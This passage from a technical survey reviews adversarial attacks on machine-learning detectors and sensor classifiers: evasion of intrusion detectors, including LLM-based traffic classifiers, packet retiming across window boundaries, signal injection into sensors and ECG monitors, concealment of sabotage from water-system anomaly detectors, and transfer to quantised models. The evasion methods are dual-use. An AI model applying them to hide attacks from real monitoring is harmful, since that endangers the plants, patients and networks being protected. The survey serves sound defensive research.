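and group features that lie close together. The attack then perturbs only the features left outside the groups, on the grounds that changing them disturbs the rest of the row less. This selected 16 of 39 features in one dataset, 30 of 77 in another and 27 of 78 in a third.

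However, a feature's weak correlation with other features doesn't show that an attacker can control it. One of their examples of a changeable feature is the size of the smallest packet in the return traffic, which the other device determines. The distance d also treats strong negative correlation as independence. It is 0 when r = 1 but reaches its maximum of 2 when r = −1, even though either feature would then determine the other.

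NetDiffuser generates flows with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. It adds noise to a real row of traffic data, then gradually removes it. After each denoising step, an attack such as FGSM or PGD slightly changes the selected features to push the detector towards a wrong answer, and the next denoising step moves the row back towards realistic values. The attacker needs full access to the detector.

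Kumar and colleagues placed a second model, MANDA, in front of the detector to remove adversarial examples. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, a general traffic dataset. The network's starting accuracy was 89.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy without MANDA | Accuracy with MANDA |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.4% | 62.2% |
| NetDiffuser with FGSM | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 16.4% | 63.7% |
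| NetDiffuser with PGD | 67.5% | 48.3% |

NetDiffuser outperforms ordinary attacks only when the MANDA filter is in place, and is much weaker than them without it. The filter then lowers the detector's accuracy, presumably by discarding harmless rows and keeping altered ones. Kumar and colleagues define attack success rate as the relative loss of accuracy after filtering. By that measure, NetDiffuser's largest gain over an ordinary attack was 29.9 percentage points, but on another dataset and network the gain was below one point.

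None of the three datasets focuses on IoT, and the method outputs rows of features without corresponding packets. Kumar and colleagues compared the rows statistically with real data and inspected some by eye. These checks test whether the rows look plausible, but not whether they still describe an attack. This matters especially here because the denoising regenerates the whole row, including the features that the attack step doesn't change.

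### Changing only what the attacker controls

Some newer detectors write the features of a network flow as text and ask a large language model to classify it. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, July 2026) attacks seven such models after grouping the features by how much control an attacker has over them. An attacker directly controls features such as the bytes they send, indirectly influences aggregates such as connection rates, and has no control over features such as the bytes they get back. The attack changes only the directly controlled features, which are 27 of the 83 in the IoT dataset RT-IoT2022.

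Li made the adversarial examples on an XGBoost surrogate, without querying the targets. The table gives the share of initially correct predictions that became wrong under a version of PGD, averaged over perturbation budgets from 1% to 50% of each feature's range. Like XGBoost, LightGBM is built from decision trees.

| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
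| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

Language models were far more vulnerable than LightGBM on the IoT data but less vulnerable on HIKARI-2021, so neither is consistently more robust. As Li points out, the low attack success rates against the neural network probably reflect poor transfer from a tree-based surrogate rather than real resistance. Attacks that changed one feature at a time barely transferred to the language models on RT-IoT2022, with an average success rate of 0.5%.

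Much of the language models' weakness may not depend on the attack's design. On RT-IoT2022, the designed perturbation changed 60.7% of one model's correct labels, and random perturbations of the same size to the same features changed 45.2%. When Li presented the features in a different text format, random perturbations worked as well as the designed ones or better. The text could also contain fractional packet counts, which no real flow has. On NSL-KDD, rounding these counts to whole numbers reduced the attack's success rate by 22% to 26% at the larger budgets.

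Freezing the features outside the attacker's direct control can also create impossible rows. If the camera's total rises from 1,000 to 1,100 bytes while its packet count stays at 10 and its average packet size stays frozen at 100, the values are inconsistent. Li reports a constraint violation rate of 0%, but this confirms only that the frozen features didn't change. Li also states that the method doesn't enforce whole numbers, dependencies between features or the attack's malicious function, and that it wasn't tested with replayed traffic. A wrong label doesn't always let an attack evade detection either, since a flood that the model mistakes for a network scan would still raise an alarm.

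### Moving packets across a window boundary

Detectors for industrial networks often divide time into fixed windows and compute features for each one. This assumes that the window in which a packet arrives reflects what the system was really doing. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (October 2026), Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi exploit that assumption with what they call a phantom-state attack. It changes only the timing of the attacker's own packets, whereas other attacks on industrial detectors falsify sensor readings.

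Suppose the windows are 2 seconds long and packets arrive at 0.2, 0.5, 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. The first window holds three packets with an average gap of 0.85 seconds. If the attacker delays the third packet by 0.15 seconds, it arrives at 2.05 and falls into the second window. The first window now holds two packets with an average gap of 0.3 seconds, and most of the features in both windows have changed.

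The attack shifts a packet only if it can reach the nearest boundary within the limit

$$\beta = \min(\sigma, \Delta_{\max}),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gaps between packets in that flow and Δ_max is an overall cap. In the example, σ is about 0.45 seconds, so the delay would pass as ordinary variation.

The attacker computes all of this from the timing of their own traffic, so they don't need to query the detector or use a surrogate model. An older timing attack, TANTRA, also avoided queries, but Ennaji and colleagues explain that it had to train a neural network on normal traffic recorded from the target's network and imitate that traffic's delays. The phantom-state attack doesn't imitate anything, but it still needs a reasonable guess at the length and starting point of the windows, much as a Wi-Fi attacker may need to know a recogniser's timing.

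Ennaji and colleagues tested three types of detector on ToN-IoT and DataSense, a 2025 dataset from a testbed of 40 industrial and IoT devices. They measured success as the share of previously detected attack windows that the detector no longer flagged. The table gives results for some attack categories with a cap of 1 second.

| Dataset and category | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
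| DataSense, DDoS | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| DataSense, malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| ToN-IoT, DDoS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two DDoS results differ so much because the DataSense attack sends packets slowly to tie up connections, leaving few packets in each window. Moving a few of them can greatly change a window or empty it. An emptied window produces no record, and these figures count it as a success, so part of the 96.3% comes from missing records rather than misclassified ones. The moved packets are now in a neighbouring window, where the detector might still catch them.

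A cap of 1 second is also loose for 2-second windows, since every packet is within 1 second of a boundary. On average, the attack moved 78.4% of the targeted packets at this cap and 8.7% at a cap of 0.1 seconds. Larger shifts were easier to detect. The share of backdoor traffic that escaped four timing checks fell from 83.6% at the smallest cap to 34.0% at the largest.

This experiment came closer to real traffic than the others because Ennaji and colleagues shifted timestamps in recorded packets and recomputed every feature from the result. Their own consistency check still found altered windows whose packet counts, durations and gaps didn't fit together. These made up 2.6% to 15.1% of the altered windows for ToN-IoT backdoor traffic and 7.5% to 47.7% for ransomware, depending on the cap. In several DataSense categories, the share came close to or exceeded the roughly 44% to 67% they found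 for attacks that edit features directly. They also didn't send the retimed packets over a network or check that the attacks still worked. Retiming leaves the packets' contents unchanged, which helps preserve the attack, but an attack can also depend on timing. For example, a packet that answers a message from the victim can't leave before that message arrives, but someone editing a recording can still give it an earlier timestamp.

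## Do the attacks work on physical sensors and industrial equipment?

Signals injected into real sensors have fooled classifiers in laboratory tests, but much less often than similar perturbations added to stored data. Attacks on industrial monitoring look stronger, largely because the attacker in those studies edits the readings on their way to the control room without having to interfere with a sensor.

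### How sound and radio waves change a reading

*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) surveys attacks that make a sensor's digital output differ from the quantity it measures. One such attack uses radio waves to add sound to a microphone's recording. This definition excludes holding a flame to a temperature sensor, because the sensor then correctly reports a real temperature.

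Sound can shake the microscopic mass inside an accelerometer, especially near the frequency at which the mass naturally vibrates. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of acoustic attacks on virtual-reality and similar headsets, models the reading as

$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_0 A_1 \cos(2\pi F t + \phi).$$

Here s is the true acceleration. The sound adds a wave with strength A₁, frequency F and phase φ, and A₀ describes how much the sound weakens on its way to the device.

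This wave usually has a much higher frequency than any human movement, so a filter should remove it. But if some of it gets through, the converter can record it as a slower wave. At 50 samples a second, a 51 Hz vibration completes slightly more than one cycle between samples, so the samples form a 1 Hz wave. Strong vibration can also overload an amplifier. If the amplifier cuts off the peaks on one side more than the other, the average reading shifts.

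Radio waves get in through the wiring. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain that any conductor in a sensor can act as an antenna. Amplifiers are also slightly nonlinear, so their output includes a small multiple of the square of their input. For an injected wave cos(ωt), that square is

$$\cos^2(\omega t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\omega t).$$

A filter can remove the fast second term but leaves the constant ½, which looks like a real change in the measured quantity. If the attacker slowly varies the strength of the radio wave, this offset rises and falls with it.

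### Why the attacker has little control

Malware that edits a wristband's two-second window can set each of its 300 numbers separately. Someone playing a tone at the wristband can adjust the tone's strength, frequency and phase, but the hardware determines how each axis responds. Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*, point out that an outside attacker can't know exactly what values an injected signal will produce in the circuit. Attackers who transmit over an unknown radio channel have a similar problem. *PowerRadio* (2024), which injects signals through power and ground wiring, also describes producing a precise output as a significant challenge.

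The attacks are also limited by range and hardware. In the attacks that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, sound affected motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors from at most 7.7 metres away, and many radio attacks worked only within 10 centimetres. The attacker also has to know which frequencies affect the target. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the accidental flaws these attacks exploit often differ between sensor models, hardware versions and surroundings. Even at close range, the effects can be crude. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an antenna placed within 20 centimetres of a camera produced noisy dots and coloured strips in the pictures.

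Crude interference can disrupt a machine that constantly corrects its own movement, because the machine responds to errors that aren't there. Tu and colleagues built a program that tracked how a self-balancing scooter moved and adjusted the injected signal to steer it, without access to the scooter's sensor readings. Crude interference is less likely to work on a classifier. Xiao and colleagues explain that neural networks can often ignore noisy or limited corruption, so an attacker usually has to design the attack around the model's weaknesses. Even a successful attack may not make the whole system fail. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on autonomous vehicles and concluded that fooling one component doesn't guarantee harm to the vehicle.

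### False heartbeats through a wire

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues tested how much of an attack remains effective on real hardware in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021). They attacked a convolutional network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes with 93.4% accuracy. They designed one perturbation to make any beat look like class S, a premature beat that starts in the upper part of the heart, and another to make it look like class V, a premature beat from the ventricles.

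Each perturbation was shorter than a heartbeat and had to work on any beat, at any position within it. Ono and colleagues looked for the δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{b,\tau}\big[\log P(t \mid b + \delta_\tau)\big] - \lambda \sum_k |M_k\, F(\delta)_k|.$$

The first part is the average log-probability of the target class t over many heartbeats b and random time shifts τ. The second part penalizes perturbations that rely on frequencies the ECG filter removes, since those never reach the network. F is the Fourier transform, and M is 1 for the removed frequencies and 0 for the rest. The attack also limits the height of the perturbation, because a tall pulse could make the software count an extra heartbeat.

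For the physical test, they attached electrodes to a participant with no known heart disorder. A signal generator measured the rhythm and height of the heartbeats for five seconds, scaled the prepared perturbation to match and added it to the ECG voltage by wire. Each trial lasted two minutes and included 40 injections. They ran ten trials with each perturbation and ten without any.

| Target class | Success on stored heartbeats | Extra target-class beats per 40 injections |
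|---|---|---|
| S | 65.4% | 4.8 (12%) |
| V | 56.2% | 3.1 (8%) |

The result for class V is clearer than the result for class S, because the network never reported a V beat without an attack. It already reported an average of 11.6 false S beats per trial, which rose to 16.4 under attack, so normal variation could account for part of that increase. The V perturbation also caused the network to give about 45 beats per trial a label that was neither normal nor V, so the attack disrupted the diagnosis much more often than it produced the intended one.

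Ono and colleagues attribute the loss partly to hardware noise and partly to timing. Their device stretched the perturbation to fit the average gap between beats over five seconds, but real gaps vary. The perturbation could also land on the tallest peak of a heartbeat. The software rescales every beat to run from 0 to 1, so adding the S perturbation's full height of about 0.19 to that peak would shrink the rest of the beat by 16%. Training with random shifts should have made the perturbation more robust to some of these problems, but it didn't cover errors in length or hardware noise.

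The attacker also needed full knowledge of the network and physical access to the monitor. Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff the most plausible attackers, since a specialist who saw the trace would probably become suspicious.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) reports a wireless attack, using radio waves, on an armband that recognises gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. The attacker had full knowledge of the recognition network. From a metre away, the attack reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3% and produced the intended gesture about 25% of the time. Random noise sent at the same power reduced accuracy to 75.2%, so more than half of the drop didn't depend on the attack's design.

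This evidence is weak because the paper's figures contradict each other. The paper reports 58.3% accuracy for two different transmitter powers, and for the same conditions it reports 58.3% in one place and a fall to 39.5% in another.

Other recent attacks use sound against motion sensors but don't target activity classifiers. *Siren Song* disturbs a headset's estimate of its own position. *Banshee* (2026) disturbs the gyroscope that stabilises a camera, so that a visual tracker starts following a different target. Both attacks act on real sensors, but they affect the model by changing how a device moves or where it appears to be. They don't show that an attacker could inject the detailed perturbations that fool activity classifiers in software.

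Much of the evidence on industrial machines still comes from stored data. *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of AI agents that schedule maintenance, takes its sensor attack from earlier work on NASA's jet-engine dataset. That work computed universal perturbations for models that predict how much longer an engine will last.

### Hiding an attack on a water system

In an industrial plant, small computers called programmable logic controllers collect readings from sensors and send them to a control centre. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who has already tampered with the pumps or valves of a water system. To hide the effects, the attacker alters the readings on their way from the controllers to the control centre.

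The defender uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces unusual readings less accurately, so the detector raises an alarm when the average squared error is too high:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2 > \theta.$$

Here s is a sensor's reading, o is the network's reconstruction of it and n is the number of sensors. The threshold θ is higher than 99.5% of the errors on normal training data. The detector averages the error over several time steps to reduce false alarms.

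Erba and colleagues compared three ways to hide the tampering:

- **Replay** sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier, normal day.
- **The iterative attack** requires full knowledge of the detector. It finds the sensor with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the best one, then repeats until the alarm stops or it runs out of attempts.
- **The learned attack** requires no access to the detector. The attacker records normal readings and trains another autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

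They tested these on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and WADI, recordings of 82 sensors in a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The table shows the detector's recall (the share of time steps under attack that it flagged) on WADI. Recall was 0.68 without concealment.

| Sensors altered | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
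| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those on one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

By altering only four sensors, the iterative attack cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Erba and colleagues favoured the attacker by choosing the sensors that the unrestricted attack had changed most often. But the iterative attack did equally well under the more realistic restriction of altering only the sensors connected to one controller. Full knowledge of the detector mattered more than the choice of sensors, since the learned attack, which lacked that knowledge, cut recall only to 0.27 with four sensors.

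Replaying only some of the readings often made the tampering easier to detect. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. On WADI, replaying 15 to 60 sensors raised recall, while replaying fewer or more lowered it slightly or substantially. Replaying the sensors on one BATADAL controller also lowered recall, to 0.36. These drops are exceptions to Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay increases detection whenever the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors.

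### How related sensors limit and help the attacker

Suppose three flow meters on one pipe normally agree, and a toy detector reconstructs each reading as the average of all three. An attacker opens a valve, and the meters read 10, 10 and 7. The average is 9, so the mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, which is above the alarm threshold of 1.8.

| What the attacker does | Readings | Error |
|---|---|---|
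| Nothing | (10, 10, 7) | 2 |
| Replays the first meter | (13, 10, 7) | 6 |
| Chooses a better value for the first meter | (8.5, 10, 7) | 1.5 |
| Chooses a value for the third meter | (10, 10, 10) | 0 |
| Replays all three meters | (13, 13, 13) | 0 |

Yesterday's flow of 13 is a normal value, but it disagrees with today's other two readings and triples the error. A carefully chosen value for the same meter stops the alarm. Altering the third meter works best because it contributes most of the error. This probably explains why four sensors out of 82 can be enough. The detector averages the errors, so an attacker can bring the average below the threshold by changing the few readings that contribute most.

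The relationships between sensors also help the attacker, because the learned attack uses the readings available to it to calculate the altered ones. When Erba and colleagues gave it access to only the sensors on one WADI controller, the detector's recall was 0.45. With access to all 82 sensors, but still altering only the same ones, the attack lowered recall to 0.36. The attack can also work on different detectors, because they all learn how the same water system normally behaves. On BATADAL, altering all 43 sensors reduced an LSTM detector's recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and a convolutional detector's from 0.67 to 0.18.

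*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in medical monitors, using altered recordings of ECG and pulse signals measured together in the same patients. One simulated monitor raised a heart-rate alarm only if the two signals agreed. Replaying just the pulse signal created a mismatch that suppressed 38% of the monitor's alarms on records with genuine emergencies. Coordinated replay of both signals suppressed 48% and evaded every detector tested. Requiring agreement can therefore help an attacker silence an alarm, even if the attacker controls only one sensor.

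### A live test on the water testbed

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on the WADI testbed, where it read 62 sensors every 10 seconds. During seven hours of normal operation, it raised two false alarms lasting 10 minutes each. They then manipulated the equipment in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes. The detector detected four of the five manipulations when nothing concealed them, but none when either the iterative or the learned attack did.

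The learned attack took about 5 milliseconds to compute each set of false readings, easily fast enough to keep up with the plant. The physical manipulation was real, but the researchers simulated the changes to the readings instead of intercepting them on the network. They also gave the attacker control of all 62 sensors, so the test didn't show whether an attacker who controlled only four could succeed in a live attack.

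### Use outside research

The closest real precedent in this literature is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges. According to Erba and colleagues, it changed the centrifuges' speed and falsified the reported sensor readings to avoid detection. Real attackers have therefore hidden physical sabotage behind false data, but Stuxnet's false readings were not perturbations designed to fool a trained model.

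Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2019 that signal-injection attacks on sensors had been carried out openly only in laboratories. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv covered work from 2024 to 2026 on hardware injection against classifiers and on inertial, medical and machine-vibration sensors. They found no documented use of an adversarial example against an IoT product outside research, and no physical attack on a classifier that reads machine vibrations. The searches didn't cover news reports or incident databases, where a real case would be more likely to appear, and a victim might never discover that a wrong reading was caused deliberately.

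## Do attacks carry over to another model, wearer or chip?

An attacker who can't inspect a deployed model has to design the perturbation on a surrogate model, and the attack works only if the perturbation also fools the deployed one. Results vary widely. Perturbations designed on Kim and colleagues' surrogate fooled seven different Wi-Fi recognisers, while Su and colleagues' perturbations had only a weak effect on other forecasters.

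Wearables make it even harder for an attack to carry over. The target model's training data may come from different people or a sensor on a different part of the body than the attacker's data, and the wearable's chip may store numbers less precisely than the attacker's computer does.

### People, body positions and datasets

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, ran the first broad test of these differences. They used accelerometer data from three public datasets. UCI covers 30 people with a phone at the waist, MHEALTH covers 10 people with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, and Daily Log covers 7 people during daily life. They cut the data into 2.56-second windows and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. They measured success as the percentage of altered examples that the target model mislabeled (untargeted attacks) or labeled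 as the attacker's chosen activity (targeted attacks).

They first tested whether attacks carry over between different kinds of model trained on the same data. They computed 45 statistics for each window and used them as inputs to a small neural network and five other models: a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and logistic regression. They then made adversarial examples against the network using iterative FGSM with ε = 0.5 and tested them on the other five.

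| Dataset | Untargeted, same network | Untargeted, other models | Targeted, same network | Targeted, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 99.8% | 84–90% | 99.3% | 25–42% |
| MHEALTH | 97.0% | 80–86% | 98.5% | 5–72% |
| Daily Log | 89.4% | 52–80% | 92.3% | 0.1–6% |

The untargeted rates are high, but the attack used a large budget: an ε of 0.5 is a quarter of the data's full range. The study doesn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size. The attack also changed each statistic separately, which can produce combinations that no real window has. On UCI, the untargeted examples fooled decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers about 86% of the time each, although Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend both as harder to fool.

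The Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes, fooled the original network on every UCI window but fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier on only 7% of them. A change that barely crosses one model's decision boundary can easily fail to cross another's.

To test transfer between people, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained one convolutional network on half of the people in each dataset and another with the same architecture on the other half. This time the networks read raw accelerometer data, and the budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.9. Untargeted examples transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log, while targeted examples mostly failed on all three. Someone attacking a stranger's activity tracker might therefore make it report the wrong activity without being able to choose which one.

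Transfer between body positions depended heavily on the pair:

| Examples made on | Tested on | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right wrist | Chest | up to over 90% | up to 80% |
| Left ankle | Right wrist | up to 98% | about 0% |
| Chest | Left ankle | 0–40% | about 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only three pairs of sensors, each in one direction, and the untargeted result from ankle to wrist doesn't fit the pattern.

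Another problem is that the study tested the target model on altered recordings from the other sensor's position, which the model classified poorly even before they were altered. The chest model, for example, classified only 24% of unaltered wrist recordings correctly. A real attacker would alter the target sensor's own readings, and the study doesn't test whether a perturbation designed for one position works on readings from another.

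Attacks transferred between datasets least often when the perturbation limit (ε) was realistically small. When examples made on UCI were tested on an MHEALTH model, the best untargeted attack succeeded 0.2% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 40% at ε = 0.9. No targeted attack succeeded in that test. From Daily Log to UCI, the best untargeted rates at the same ε values were 25% and 83%.

The targeted rate from Daily Log to UCI peaked at 11.7%, but I doubt that the attack caused even that.

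The rate was highest at the smallest budget, but a working attack should succeed more often as the budget grows. At that smallest budget, FGSM produced the intended label, "sitting", for 0.4% of examples on the network it was designed for and 11.5% on the other. The second network would probably have labelled many of those windows "sitting" without the attack.

Across all these tests, targeted attacks transferred better when the target model could also classify the source's unaltered data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh therefore advise companies to train on private data. Private data may help less if the company builds its model on a published one. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies this situation for electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The attacker has a public encoder, the part of a network that turns a recording into a compact description, but no access to the private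 model built on it.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

Many IoT models run on microcontrollers, small chips with very little memory, an approach called TinyML. In *TinyML Security* (2024), Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues list a microcontroller with 640 kilobytes of memory, compared with 8 gigabytes in a phone. They counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, but only 9 on TinyML security.

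Developers use **quantisation**, which stores each number in fewer bits, to make networks fit on the chip. A network with 100,000 weights takes up 400 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits per weight and 100 kilobytes at 8 bits. The chip usually rounds the inputs and the values passed between layers too.

An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. If the inputs run from −4 to 4, these values are s = 8/256, or about 0.031, apart, and the chip replaces a reading x with

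$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/s).$$

If an attacker adds 0.010 to a reading of 1.000, which is less than half a rounding step, the result rounds back to 1.000 and the change disappears. But a reading of 1.014 normally rounds to 1.000 and is just below a rounding boundary. Adding 0.010 makes it round up to 1.031, so rounding makes the attacker's change about three times as large.

These two effects balance out over many readings. If the readings are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 0.010 pushes about 32% of them over a boundary, and each of those moves by a full step of 0.031. In a wristband's window of 300 numbers, about 96 would move, for a total change of about 3.0, the same as 300 changes of 0.010. Rounding the inputs therefore gives little protection against a perturbation that relies on many tiny changes adding up.

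Rounding makes a perturbation harder to find. A rounded value changes in steps, so its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. An attacker might estimate the slope by moving a reading up and down by 0.005 and comparing the results. At 1.000, both versions round to the same value, so the slope seems to be zero. At 1.014, they round to different values, and the slope seems about three times too steep. These errors lead the attacker to search in the wrong directions, even though the model may still be just as easy to fool.

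In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) treat this as a form of gradient masking. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on misleading gradients, which a better-designed attack could get around.

### Are 8-bit models harder to fool?

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three image classifiers for microcontrollers at 8 bits, 16 bits and full precision (32 bits). The table shows some results for a network that recognises ten kinds of object. Before any attack, it was 88.3% accurate at full precision and 87.5% at 8 bits. The last column shows the results when they made adversarial examples on the full-precision version and gave them to the 8-bit one.

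| Attack | Accuracy at full precision | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square attack | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 0.0% | not tested | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | not tested | 9.8% |

ZOO estimates gradients by making small test changes to the input, and the Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Both use the model's class probabilities. The Boundary attack uses only the model's predicted labels, starting with a large change and gradually shrinking it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD.

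The 8-bit model looks very resistant to ZOO and the Square attack when they are run on it directly. But when the Square attack was run on the full-precision version, it found examples that cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 29.9%, so the direct attack had missed perturbations that work. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a similar warning sign, in which attacks without access to a model succeed while attacks with full access fail. The absence of such signs isn't proof of robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a popular list of five signs misses some cases.

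Some of the 8-bit model's resistance may be real. The Boundary attack fooled it just as often, but the changes were about seven times as large by the L2 norm. Costa and Pinto infer that inputs lie further from the 8-bit model's decision boundary. But an attack gives only an upper limit on that distance, and rounding may have made this attack's search less efficient. Rounding also seems to remove some very small perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner changes mostly failed to transfer, while AutoAttack's, which were about twice as large, transferred almost completely. Large, visible changes still work after much coarser rounding. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports mean success rates above 70% when image patches made on a 32-bit model were tried on 2-bit versions.

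An older experiment, in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019), separates the two explanations more cleanly. It used image networks trained with 1 to 4 bits. ZOO reduced accuracy to zero in networks that rounded only the weights, but left it at 56% to 83% in networks that also rounded the values passed between layers. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which used approximate gradients that ignore the rounding, cut the accuracy of those same networks to between 5% and 11%, so most of their apparent robustness to ZOO came from misleading gradients.

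### Does the hardware add a weakness?

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that studies like Costa and Pinto's apply attacks designed for full-precision networks, and so miss weaknesses specific to quantised models and their hardware. They assume an attacker who has temporary physical access to a device, can feed it inputs and sees only the labels it outputs. They collected labels for 50,000 images, trained a full-precision surrogate that agreed with the target on 82% to 84% of images, and ran FGSM and PGD on the surrogate instead of the target. The surrogate has ordinary gradients, so the target's rounding doesn't disrupt the search for adversarial examples.

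On the ten-object task, PGD reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a loss of 47.3 percentage points. Huckelberry and colleagues compare this with a loss of 19.7 points from the best of Costa and Pinto's direct attacks using class probabilities. PGD was weaker on a model that detects whether a person is in the picture, where it lowered accuracy by 10.4 points and FGSM lowered it by 12.7.

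Their results don't support their conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. The same PGD examples reduced the full-precision model's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost as large a loss as on the quantised model. On person detection, PGD did slightly more damage at full precision. They base their conclusion on the competing attacks, which work much better at full precision. One version of the Square attack lowered accuracy by 82.2 points at full precision but only 5.2 at 8 bits. This is good evidence that rounding hinders the Square attack, but not that it creates new weaknesses for a surrogate attack to exploit.

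The comparison also uses unequal budgets. The attack that achieved 19.7 points changed images by an average of 0.75 in L2 distance. The PGD attack could change each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.03, or up to 1.7 in L2 distance.

The two studies conflict less than Huckelberry and colleagues suggest when they say that their successful transfer contradicts earlier reports of poor transfer to quantised models. In Costa and Pinto's tests, transfer depended on the attack, and AutoAttack's transferred examples left the 8-bit model with only 9.8% accuracy. *Breaking TinyML* also shows that an attacker can use labels from the device instead of the original full-precision network. This makes the threat more realistic, although the attacker still has to feed the device tens of thousands of inputs.

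Quantisation can also create errors that the original model doesn't make. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) found altered images that fool the quantised version of a network but not the original, so a developer who checks only the original could miss the attack.

### An 8-bit test on sensor data

These quantisation experiments all used images. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested networks that use EEG recordings to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. It compared two convolutional networks at full precision and at 8 bits, using data from nine people. The 8-bit versions simulated the rounding in a form that still provides usable gradients, so PGD could attack them directly.

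The 8-bit version of the main network was no more robust than the full-precision version. With ε = 0.005 on standardised data, PGD reduced accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8% at full precision and to 22.6% at 8 bits, both slightly worse than guessing. If the inputs ran from −4 to 4, this ε would be about a sixth of an 8-bit step. But each EEG window contains 24,750 numbers, so many tiny changes can still add up.

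Rehman and Shafique measured transfer by comparing the accuracy lost to examples made on another model with the accuracy lost to a direct attack:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}.$$

A value of 1 means transferred examples reduce accuracy as much as direct ones. Examples made at full precision left the 8-bit network with 22.8% accuracy, which gives (57.4 − 22.8)/(57.4 − 22.6), or about 0.99. Transfer in the opposite direction was just as effective. On the 8-bit network, the direct attack was slightly stronger than the transferred one, whereas with the Square attack the transferred one was stronger. There is therefore no sign here that misleading gradients weakened PGD.

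Pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its smallest weights to zero, affected transfer more. Removing half the weights left accuracy under direct attack almost unchanged but lowered the transfer measure to between 0.93 and 0.96. With 70% of the weights removed, accuracy without an attack was already down to 26%, about the level of guessing, so the further drop of only 2 percentage points under PGD is not evidence of robustness.

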